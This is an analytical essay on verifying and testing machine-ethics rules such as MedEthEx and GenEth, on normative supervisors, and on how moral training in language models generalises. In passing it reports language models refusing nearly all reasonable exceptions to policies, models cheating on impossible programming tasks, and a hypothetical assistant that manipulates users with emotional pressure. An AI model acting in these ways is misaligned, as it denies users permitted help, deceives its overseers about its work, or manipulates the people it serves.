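The researchers disconnected the governor from the rest of the robot and gave it every possible comparison between the suggested tasks. Under each law, one task may be better than, worse than or as good as another. Two tasks and three laws give 3³ = 27 combinations. Three tasks form three pairs, which give up to 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations. They confirmed, for example, that the governor chose a task that broke the third law only when every alternative broke the first or second.

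This fully answers a narrow question, but as Dennis and Fisher point out, it doesn't show whether Asimov's laws match the values of the people around the robot.

### Are the rules the right ones?

Another of their machines is an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. Its policy treats harming people as worst, followed by harming animals, damaging itself and damaging property. It has four possible landing sites: an empty field, an empty public road, a field with overhead power lines and a field with people in it. The planner may find any one or more of these, giving 15 possible sets of options. Model checking confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available. The researchers had decided on the right answers beforehand, so this check could have exposed a mistake in the policy itself.

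Some designers consider such checks unnecessary if the people affected have read the rules and approved them. Dennis and Fisher's counterexample is the smart home that would not evacuate in a fire at night. It can switch on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. Applying their published conditions to each option gives this:

| Option | Result | Total value | Why the doctrine forbids it |
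|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | people stay in danger | 0 | the total must be positive |
| Lights only | people can see, but stay | −1 | the total must be positive |
| Evacuation only | nobody can see the way out | 0 | the total must be positive |
| Both | everyone gets out | +9 | a bad effect is the means to a good one |

To decide whether the lights are a means, the program recalculates the result with the lights off and everything else unchanged. The people would no longer get out, so the lights count as a cause of their safety. The doctrine also forbids doing nothing, so the house has no permissible option.

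People can see without the lights during the day, so this objection doesn't arise then, and a daytime test wouldn't reveal the fault. The property that Dennis and Fisher tried to verify covered both day and night. Many people asked to approve the model might also have missed the problem.

*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) proposes writing selected moral values as properties that a computer can check while an AI system is learning and when it chooses an action. In the demonstration, protecting life has a priority of 100, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40. The program compares two actions on one value at a time, starting with the highest priority, and stops at the first difference. If an attacker asks where someone is, the program therefore ranks a lie above a truth that would endanger a life, and nobody has to write an exception for lying.

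Non-discrimination has a priority of only 80, but it is a "hard" rule, and the code checks hard rules before priorities. Protecting life is not a hard rule, so the program would endanger a life rather than discriminate. A reader who saw "Protection of Life, 100" at the top of the list would probably not expect this. Drechsler and Plump don't mention this result, though they offer the list only as an illustration, and someone might defend the result.

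### Checking every case of a learned rule

MedEthEx's learned clauses are just as easy to check. As a reminder, meeting any one of the four is enough:

1. autonomy ≥ 3
2. non-maleficence ≥ −1, beneficence ≥ −3 and autonomy ≥ −1
3. non-maleficence ≥ 1 and autonomy ≥ −2
4. beneficence ≥ 3 and autonomy ≥ −2

Anderson and colleagues mention that clauses of this kind let them confirm a principle's consistency automatically across all cases, but they don't report the results of such a check. The figures below are a new calculation from their published clauses. It tests each action against the other, so the rule may prefer one action, both or neither:

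| Result | The 18 intended cases | All 729 differentials |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers exactly one action | 18 | 578 |
| Prefers each action to the other | 0 | 151 |
| Prefers neither | 0 | 0 |

In the dilemma it was made for, the rule passes, with 11 answers of "accept" and 7 of "try again".

Outside that dilemma, it always gives at least one answer, and often two. One of the 151 cases with two answers is (0, 0, 0), a harmless tie between actions with identical scores. The other 150 are 75 contradictions, each counted once from each side.

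Suppose a confused patient refuses an operation that would greatly improve her life but probably also cause her severe harm. Trying again to persuade her scores (−2, 2, −1), and accepting her refusal scores (2, −2, 1). The differentials for trying again are (−4, 4, −2), which meet clause 4, and those for accepting are (4, −4, 2), which meet clause 3. Under the rule, each action is preferable to the other, so the advice could depend on which one the program tests first. This can't happen in the original dilemma, because the recommended treatment there never does harm.

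The rule can also prefer an action that is worse on all three duties. For example, an action with differentials of (−1, −3, −1) meets clause 2, which allows a small loss on each duty and doesn't require a gain on any. In 15 combinations, the rule prefers an action that is worse on at least one duty and better on none.

Comparing the clauses' minimums reveals the contradictions without listing all 729 cases. Suppose one clause requires a differential of at least v on some duty and another requires at least w. If the first action meets one clause and the second action meets the other, the first action's differential d must be at least v, and −d must be at least w. Such a number exists only if v + w is 0 or less. Two clauses therefore contradict each other in at least one case if their minimums add up to 0 or less on every duty. For clauses 3 and 4, the sums are 1 − 4 = −3, −4 + 3 = −1 and −2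 − 2 = −4, so they contradict each other. Clause 1 never contradicts any clause, because its autonomy minimum of 3 makes every autonomy sum positive. Four clauses give ten pairs to check, counting each clause paired with itself, and the method is as easy with twenty duties as with three.

### Going round in a circle

A robot with more than two options needs its rule to rank them. Anderson and Anderson write that a principle can define a transitive relation, meaning that if A is preferable to B and B to C, then A is preferable to C. MedEthEx's rule doesn't always meet this condition.

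Suppose a lucid patient refuses a treatment that would prevent severe harm. Accepting the refusal scores (−2, 0, 2), and trying again scores (2, 0, −1). A compromise, such as leaving her alone tonight and sending a doctor in the morning, might score (0, 0, 1). The rule then compares them like this:

| Preferred | Rejected | Differentials | Clause met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Try again | (−4, 0, 3) | 1 |
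| Try again | Compromise | (2, 0, −2) | 3 |
| Compromise | Accept | (2, 0, −1) | 3 |

Each comparison has only one answer, but together the comparisons form a cycle. Whichever action the robot takes, the rule ranks another above it, and a sorting program's result would depend on the order in which it received the actions.

MedEthEx compared only two actions in one dilemma, so all these faults arise from reusing its rule, not from the published program. However, Anderson and colleagues intended to test whether the rule worked in other dilemmas involving the same three duties, and they did use it in EthEl.

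GenEth's driving principle contradicts itself in the dilemma it was made for. Suppose the driver is about to hit a pedestrian, and the car could take control and scrape along a parked van instead. Taking control better prevents harm to people, which is enough to make it preferable under one clause, but leaving the driver in charge better prevents damage to vehicles, which is enough under another. The principle therefore ranks each action above the other.

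This is common among the possible cases. Taking control always reduces the driver's autonomy, and the scales allow 9 × 5 × 9 × 9 = 3,645 combinations of the other four differentials. By the same kind of calculation, the principle gives a single answer in 1,070 of them and both answers in 2,575, or 71%. Many of these combinations may never occur on a road, and the Andersons say that a principle learned from so few cases doesn't cover everything an assisted-driving system might do.

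### Repairing the rule

The obvious remedy is to show each contradiction to an ethicist as a new case. GenEth already suggests what type of case might refine a principle, and a contradiction is a good candidate. If the ethicist decided that the risky operation wasn't worth the harm, the learner could add a non-maleficence minimum of −3 to clause 4. That would only reduce the double answers from 151 to 131, so the ethicist would need to judge quite a few more cases.

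A program could also always test both directions and pass the case to a person whenever both succeed. Drechsler and Plump's program does something similar with ties, reporting them as undecided instead of choosing arbitrarily.

Their ranking method suggests a more thorough repair, because it can't produce a circle. It gives every action a place in a single order, like words in a dictionary. MedEthEx's answers fit this form if someone rewrites them as three prohibitions, with the most important first:

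1. Don't press a patient whose refusal is fully autonomous.
2. Don't cause or allow harm, or let the patient miss a large benefit.
3. Don't press a patient at all.

The first prohibition on which two actions differ decides between them. This reproduces all 18 answers. When the confused patient refuses the risky operation, both actions break the second prohibition, so the third one decides, and the nurse should accept the refusal. The new form guarantees only that the program won't contradict itself, so a person still has to judge whether that answer is right.

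### What the proof takes for granted

All these checks start from scores that have already been worked out. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, surveyed the main programs that reason explicitly about ethics, including GenEth, and found that they mostly do the same. The programs' case studies either interpreted situations in very simple ways or relied on an outside source for the right interpretation. The developers of one system, which decides whether an autonomous weapon may fire, describe accurate identification of targets as "a major assumption of this research".

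Drechsler and Plump acknowledge the same gap in their own program. They imagine an assistant that steers a user towards a decision with misleading emotional pressure. If the part of the system that describes the situation fails to label this as manipulation, the program may approve it, and its decision will be formally correct. The guarantee depends on the abstraction, the step that turns a real conversation into a few symbols. They compare this to the verification of computer chips, where a proof covers the design on file and can't detect errors in the model.

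An exhaustive check of the rule can show which scoring mistakes matter most. In seven of MedEthEx's nine combinations of harm and lost benefit, the advice depends on whether the refusal is fully autonomous. If the nine combinations were equally common and the system misjudged autonomy 5% of the time, it would give the wrong advice in about 4% of cases (5% × 7/9), even if it applied the clauses perfectly. But confusing some harm with severe harm never changes the advice. A hospital that wanted to improve this system should therefore spend its money on recognising confusion and outside pressure rather than on grading harm more finely.

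### Checking again after every change

A proof applies only to the version of the rule that someone checked. Dennis and Fisher imagine a machine that gradually learns its user's values and stores them as explicit rules. They suggest that, as it adapts, it could verify itself again using a set of standard scenarios and flag any user preferences that seem contrary to ordinary ethics.

The driving principle that GenEth learned from four cases would have left the driver in charge with a person directly ahead. One standard scenario with a pedestrian would have revealed the problem. Testing the five clauses of the final principle for contradictions takes only 15 comparisons, so a developer could easily repeat the test after each new case.

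A policy stored in a large neural network has no clauses to compare, but a separate program can check each action before the agent takes it. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) describes one such program, called a supervisor. People write its norms by hand, including norms that define terms. In a small version of Pac-Man, for example, the player must be benevolent, eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. At each step, the supervisor translates the state of the game into logical facts, and a theorem prover determines whether the norms forbid a move.

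The supervisor can block forbidden moves during play. If every move breaks a norm, it recommends the ones that break the fewest. It can also work during training, where it gives the player a penalty for each forbidden move. Neufeld tested both uses over 1,000 games:

| Penalties in training | Blocking in play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
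| yes | no | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| no | yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| yes | yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

Blocking alone prevented every violation but ruined the player's game, because the player had never learned to plan around the norms. Neufeld compares this to a car that has to turn back at a private road when it could have taken another route from the start.

Penalties alone kept the score up, but the player still ate about one ghost every seven games. The "provable" in the title therefore applies to the verdict on each move, not to the behaviour the player learns from those verdicts. Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies count as ethical, but the proof concerns ideal policies, which training may not reach.

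With both methods together, the player ate only one ghost in 1,000 games. This was an accident: the player ate the capsule that makes ghosts edible and collided with a ghost at the same moment. The supervisor had presumably checked the state before the move, when the ghost wasn't yet edible, so its description of the situation was slightly out of date even in a game on a 5-by-3 grid.

The norms are easy to edit. When Neufeld added explicit permission to eat blue ghosts and trained the player again, it went back to eating an average of 0.851 blue ghosts per game. But the penalties can't yet express duties that arise only after a violation. For example, a robot should deliver medicine on time, and if it doesn't, it should at least tell the nurse. The supervisor would give the same penalty to a robot that reports the missed dose and one that says nothing. This is a serious gap for ethics because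 Ross's duty of reparation also arises only after a violation.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) proposes a similar division, in which a reasoning unit works out the agent's obligations and separate modules are meant to guarantee that the agent complies with them.

### Testing a verdict model

A supervisor is little help when the machine must produce the moral verdict itself, because written norms that could check every verdict would make the model unnecessary. Drechsler and Plump consider it unrealistic to verify the internals of an arbitrary language model with current techniques. The remaining option is testing, and Charisi and colleagues suggest that one could state a machine's ethical requirements as a "statistical envelope" around a large, possibly random set of test cases.

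Suppose a care home draws 3,000 situations at random from those its robot will face, and an ethicist finds the model's verdict acceptable in every one. If the model failed in one situation out of 1,000, the chance of 3,000 acceptable verdicts would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The care home can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

More generally, if n independent tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n. A bound of one in a million would therefore take three million judged verdicts without a failure. If one test failed, the care home would need about 4,700 tests in total to establish the same 0.1% bound. Even a 0.1% failure rate may be too high, because a robot that makes 50 decisions a day would get about 18 wrong each year.

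The bound holds only for situations drawn in the same way as the test cases. Suppose one situation in 10,000 involves a lucid patient whose religion forbids a life-saving drug. There is a 74% chance that the 3,000 tests include no such patient, so the model could get every such case wrong and still pass. The tests also have to be independent. If someone writes 30 situations and rewords each one 100 times, the care home gets 3,000 answers but learns about little more than 30 situations.

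Developers can instead choose cases to cover rare and dangerous situations. This finds faults better, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because the cases don't represent an ordinary week on the ward. A care home would need both kinds of test and would have to repeat them whenever the developers retrained the model, because the old results would describe the previous version.

Readable rules reduce but don't eliminate the need for statistics. If a language model judges from what a patient says whether her refusal is fully autonomous, the care home can prove properties of the rules' clauses but still has to test the accuracy of the model's judgments.

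### When proofs are cheap

Formal software verification used to take years of expert effort, so few projects attempted it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) explains that people can trust a proof written by a language model, even one that makes things up, because a small, separately verified program checks every step and rejects invalid proofs.

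Proofs that are easier to produce would be welcome in machine ethics, but a correct proof that the smart home obeys its doctrine wouldn't have got anyone out. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) observe in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to the specification and to the choice of model and assumptions. Wayne (2026) puts it more simply in *What TLA+ can and can't check*: "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify".

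Some important properties can be checked without anyone's answer to a moral dilemma. A principle should never prefer action A to B and also B to A, prefer actions in a cycle (A to B, B to C and C to A), or prefer an action that is worse on every duty. Outside its original dilemma, MedEthEx's rule fails all three checks. Other properties, such as always evacuating in a fire, are common sense, but somebody has to think of them. The hardest are those like "don't manipulate the patient", where people agree on the words but would struggle to say exactly which conversations they cover.

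Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues wrote in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) that written standards could not yet be turned into formal specifications that checking tools could use. Drechsler and Plump now suggest that a language model could draft formal properties from policy documents. Software would then check the drafts for contradictions and redundancy, and human experts would approve the result. This could save a lot of work, but the experts would still have to notice mistakes like the one in the smart home.

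## How far learned principles carry to new cases

A learned principle can be free of contradictions and still give the wrong answer for a new patient. Its training cases can't rule this out, because many different principles fit them.

### Why four verdicts fit many rules

MedEthEx learned from ethicists' verdicts on four of its 18 possible cases. Each of the other 14 has two possible answers, so 2¹⁴ = 16,384 different sets of answers are consistent with those verdicts.

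Common sense settles 12 of the 14, on the assumption that if a worker should accept one refusal, the same goes for any that is at least as autonomous and puts no more at stake. That leaves three tables, which differ only on patients whose refusal is not fully autonomous and risks harm but no loss of benefit:

| Some harm | Severe harm | A rule that gives these answers |
|---|---|---|
| try again | try again | MedEthEx's learned rule |
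| accept | try again | add up the grades of harm and lost benefit, and try again at 2 or more |
| accept | accept | as above, but never try again unless the patient would lose some benefit |

The verdicts don't determine which of these three to choose, so the program selects one using its preference for clauses with few minimums. Machine learning researchers call such a preference an inductive bias. Without one, a program would have no basis for answering a case it hadn't seen.

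Anderson and colleagues call whatever a clause covers beyond common sense "somewhat speculative". The program counts all these extra cases as positive until someone finds a negative one, and then it revises the clause. That is reasonable for an adviser whose user can object. But if a robot is acting alone, people may discover the negative case only after the robot has treated a patient wrongly.

### The Ethical Turing Test

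The Andersons looked for such mistakes with their questionnaire, the Ethical Turing Test. Five ethicists each answered 28 questions about medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Anderson and Anderson report that 123 of the 140 answers (88%) agreed with GenEth's principles.

One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four disagreed with it on three, three, four and seven questions. Without the project ethicist's answers, agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or 85%.

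Anderson and Anderson emphasise that a majority sided with the program on every question, but on six questions that majority also depended on the project's ethicist. The 17 disagreements fell on 11 questions, with at most two on each because a majority always agreed, so six questions had two disagreements and five had one. The four outside ethicists split evenly on the six questions with two disagreements.

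Of the 28 questions, 17 were cases from the program's own training. The principles fit those cases by construction, so an outside ethicist's agreement confirms the original verdicts but doesn't show that the principles carry over to new cases. Only the other 11 questions test that. The outside ethicists gave 44 answers to those questions, and from the totals alone, they could have agreed with the principles on anywhere from 27 to all 44.

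The most contested questions were about refused treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx addresses. The Andersons think autonomous systems are less likely to work in this area because it is so sensitive. They also expect that rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features would improve the result. It probably would, but the principles would stay the same, and real patients don't describe their situations in a way that highlights those features.

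Even perfect agreement with these ethicists would validate the principles, not prove them, and only for the kinds of cases in the questionnaire and to the extent that the ethicists are right.

### How many cases would be enough

A standard result in learning theory gives a rough idea of how many verdicts would justify confidence in a rule like MedEthEx's. The calculation below applies it to rules with four clauses.

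Each clause sets one of nine minimums, from −4 to 4, for each of three duties. That allows 9³ = 729 clauses and 729⁴, or about 282 billion, four-clause rules. If a rule is wrong in more than 5% of cases, the chance that it still fits m randomly drawn verdicts is below 0.95^m, which is less than e^(−0.05m). The chance that at least one of the bad rules fits all the verdicts is therefore less than 282 billion times e^(−0.05m). To keep this below 5%, we need

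- m ≥ (ln 729⁴ + ln 20) / 0.05 = (26.4 + 3.0) / 0.05 ≈ 590

If a program finds a four-clause rule that fits about 590 verdicts on randomly chosen cases, its designers can be 95% confident that the rule is wrong in at most 5% of similar cases.

MedEthEx could work from four judged cases because there were only 18 in total and the team chose the four deliberately. The verdict on a well-chosen case settles many others. Given the assumption about stakes and autonomy, four verdicts could have settled all 18 cases if the team had replaced the chemotherapy patient with one who risked some harm but no loss of benefit. Of the 3,060 ways to choose four cases from 18, only this one settles them all. To find it, the team would have needed to know already where the answers change. With only 18 cases, the ethicists could also have judged every one.

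This doesn't scale to principles as large as the one for the Andersons' eldercare robot, which has ten clauses and seven duties. If each duty again had nine possible minimums, learning the principle would take about 3,100 verdicts on random cases by the same formula. There would be 9⁷, or nearly 4.8 million, possible combinations of differentials, too many for anyone to search by hand for the most informative cases.

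Testing one finished rule takes far fewer verdicts than choosing among 282 billion. By the 3/n bound, 60 new random cases without a failure would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the rule's error rate is below about 5%. Eleven correct answers out of 11 such cases would show only that the error rate is below about 24%, since 0.76¹¹ is about 5%. The Ethical Turing Test's 11 new questions can't support even that, because they weren't a random sample and covered four different principles.

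The figure of 590 assumes that some four-clause rule fits all the ethicists' verdicts.

### When a feature changes sides

Philosophers disagree about whether morality is best understood in terms of principles. Generalists think it is and particularists deny it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016). Jonathan Dancy, a leading particularist, argues that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another. For example, a patient's enjoyment of an activity normally counts in its favour, but if she enjoys humiliating another patient, her enjoyment makes the activity worse.

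MedEthEx and GenEth can't represent a feature that counts for an action in one case and against it in another. The clauses in their principles set only minimums for the differences between two actions' duty scores, so if a principle prefers an action, raising one of that action's scores can never change the result. An ethicist using GenEth could replace "enjoyment" with "harmless enjoyment", but a particularist would expect new cases to keep requiring such repairs.

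Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how people could learn right from wrong without moral principles. Guarini (2006) explored this idea with a network in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* and found that classifying non-trivial cases without such principles might be possible, but that reclassifying them was more problematic.

In later simulations, Guarini trained a small network on 59 cases and tested it on another 267. In each case, Jack or Jill kills someone or allows someone to die. Some cases also give a motive, such as revenge, or a consequence, such as saving many innocent people. The network receives the case one phrase at a time and classifies the act as permissible or impermissible. It learned much better when it had to judge the unfinished versions of each case as well as the complete one.

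Nobody gave the network a moral rule, but it seemed to weigh features against one another. It had not trained on the bare case "Jack kills Jill", but it classified this as impermissible. Guarini then replaced the verb with a signal that was absent from the network's training, leaving only the consequence that someone gains freedom from an imposed burden. The network classified this as permissible. When someone killed to gain that freedom, it classified the act as impermissible. Killing apparently counted against an act more than gaining freedom counted in its favour.

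The network's internal representation supports this reading. One of these killings was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones by the distance measure Guarini used, even though the network classified it as impermissible. That would be hard to explain if the network represented "killing to gain freedom" as an indivisible feature.

Guarini concludes that the network contains implicit contributory standards. Under such a standard, a feature always counts in the same direction, but other features can change how much it counts. For example, planning a killing in advance usually makes it worse, but in a defensive war, careful planning may keep the killing within ethical limits. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* calls a standard "surveyable" if its length and complexity are restricted. People couldn't reason with a standard if the list of conditions for applying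 it were too long.

This is only weak evidence against particularism. The network received every motive and consequence as a ready-made signal from a short list, so it was not tested on the open-ended variety of features particularists have in mind. Also, if the person who labelled the cases weighed features consistently, a network that learned to reproduce those labels would appear to do so too. But the experiment does show that a machine may be following something like a principle even if nobody gave it one.

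### Training on some cases and testing on others

More recently, researchers have trained language models on one set of judged cases and tested them on another. The results depend heavily on how much the new cases differ from the training cases.

DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, used ten scenarios in which someone has to decide whether to make an exception to a policy. In one, a friend asks you to buy flour but not to pay more than $10, and the shop charges $10.01. Of the people who saw this version, 92.3% would buy it, whereas language models refused nearly all exceptions. The researchers trained models on people's answers to one scenario and tested them on the other nine. The table gives the average gap between a model's refusal rate and people's, in percentage points:

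| Model | No training | Yes/no answers, same scenario | Explanations, same scenario | Explanations, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.6 | 29.3 | 15.9 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | 16.2 | 21.9 | 15.8 |

GPT-4o, trained on only 50 explanations per scenario, kept about 70% of its improvement in new scenarios. Oddly, Gemini did better on new scenarios than on the ones it had trained on. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues tested and rejected the possibility that training simply made the models refuse less often. But the new scenarios weren't very different from the training ones. Each had a policy, a violation and a yes-or-no question, and the standard was what American lay people would do, not what ethicists would recommend.

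An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, trained a small model on 119 dilemmas to decide as a utilitarian, a deontologist (who asks what duties and prohibitions apply) or a virtue ethicist would, then tested it on 50 others. On a scale where the scores for the three theories add up to 1, utilitarian training raised the utilitarian score from 0.207 to 0.964. Deontological training raised the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657 halfway through, but the score then declined. Virtue training didn't raise the virtue score above its initial 0.586.

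These are the best scores from any point in training, and An and Du chose them using the 50 test dilemmas, which makes the results look better than they are. The test dilemmas also came from the same collection as the training dilemmas.

Models have more trouble recognising the same moral issue in an unfamiliar setting. "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" have little in common on the surface, but one dataset labels both as matters of authority. In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained an older language model, BERT, on up to 210,000 examples labelled in this way. More examples didn't improve its accuracy on new situations in one dataset and barely improved it in another, though the same model kept getting better at telling positive sentences from negative ones. Liu and colleagues argue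 that a model usually gets a new moral situation right only if its training included a similar one. The labels may be part of the problem, since people could reasonably disagree about whether a birthday party has anything to do with authority.

*MoVa* (2025) also found that GPT-4o-mini was often worse at identifying moral values in new kinds of text after training on 50 or 300 examples than with a carefully written prompt and no training. Even when training used 30,000 examples, the prompt without training was still the best method in 12 of 20 comparisons.

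The most encouraging results come from Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026). In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, they replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations about health that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, with an average gain of 11.3 percentage points across all 19. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, which is still low. Another version, trained on conversations from twelve fields, improved on 44 of 53 tests but became significantly worse on three.

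This transfer is much wider than from one refused medicine to another. But most of the tests measure whether a model is honest, safe and helpful, not whether it can balance duties in a dilemma that ethicists find difficult.

How far training carries over to new cases may also depend on which ethical theory the model learns. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, borrow the term "projectability" from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who asked which patterns in known cases justify predictions about new ones. They wrote four constitutions, one each for consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics and the idea that an AI should be subordinate to humans. They then trained versions of a small language model on answers revised to fit each constitution. They trained some versions on 500 examples covering many kinds of harmful request,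 and others on 500 examples about only harassment or only illegal acts.

All the narrowly trained versions became safer than the original model, even on kinds of request that the researchers had removed from their training. But the constitutions ranked differently on new kinds of request than on familiar ones, so designers who choose the one that does best in ordinary tests may get one that carries over poorly.

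A model should also keep its verdict when nothing morally relevant has changed. Delphi's verdicts on midday drumming failed this test. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) inserted 60 emotional images and stories with no bearing on the situation into moral test questions. In some cases this shifted language models' judgements by 30% or more, even where the right answer was obvious.

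### Recognising an untaught case

A machine whose training may not carry over to a new case should at least recognise that the case is unfamiliar and ask a person. The Andersons, who would keep machines out of disputed decisions, also want this. But MedEthEx's learned rule can't indicate uncertainty. It always gives an answer, even for differentials far from any case the ethicists judged.

One solution is to keep every rule that fits the verdicts and answer only when they all agree. In MedEthEx, the three tables that fit the verdicts agree on 16 of the 18 cases, so the program would ask an ethicist about the other two. If the ethicist said the worker should try again when the patient risks some harm, that would settle the case of severe harm too, but if the ethicist said "accept", the program would have to ask about severe harm separately. Suppose a robot makes 50 of these decisions a day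 and all 18 cases are equally common. Five or six decisions a day would fall in the two unsettled cases, but after one or two answers the robot would never have to ask again.

However, rules can give the same answer in a case that divides ethicists. Anderson and Anderson suggest that a clause might carry a degree of certainty, perhaps based on the size of the majority that agreed on its training cases. A robot could then act on a clause with unanimous support and consult a person before relying on one with a narrow majority. The six questions that split the outside ethicists would be good candidates for consulting a person.

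*Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that explicitly tests whether a scenario is new. The program groups scenarios into contexts according to how people judged them. It compares the percentages of people who blamed, were neutral towards or supported the person in the scenario with the averages for each existing context, and creates a new context if the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the closest one is 0.12 or more. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. Of the people who judged it, 17.6% blamed the farmer, 23.5% were neutral and 58.8% supported him. The divergence from the closest context is about 0.06, so the scenario joins an existing context.

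This test needs people's judgements of the new case, which a robot on a ward wouldn't have. For a case without them, another part of the program predicts the context from features such as "late at night". Overall, the program's predictions matched the majority's judgement about 60% of the time. Language models that answered directly matched it about 30% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing among blame, neutral and support.

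This part always selects a context, even when the case fits none of them well. Morlat and colleagues publish its scores for the farmer, which convert to probabilities of about 38% for the selected context and 28% for the second most likely. A designer could have the program consult a person whenever the highest probability is this low.

None of these methods solves the problem of wrong or missing features, which can make an unfamiliar case look familiar. In the farmer example, the program recorded the feature "armed attacker", but the description mentions only a stranger walking.

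A patient might refuse a tablet because she has noticed that it is meant for the man in the next room. A robot that evaluates only harm, benefit and autonomy will treat this as an ordinary refusal and will not ask for help. Patients and staff therefore need their own way to call a person, even when the robot detects nothing unusual.
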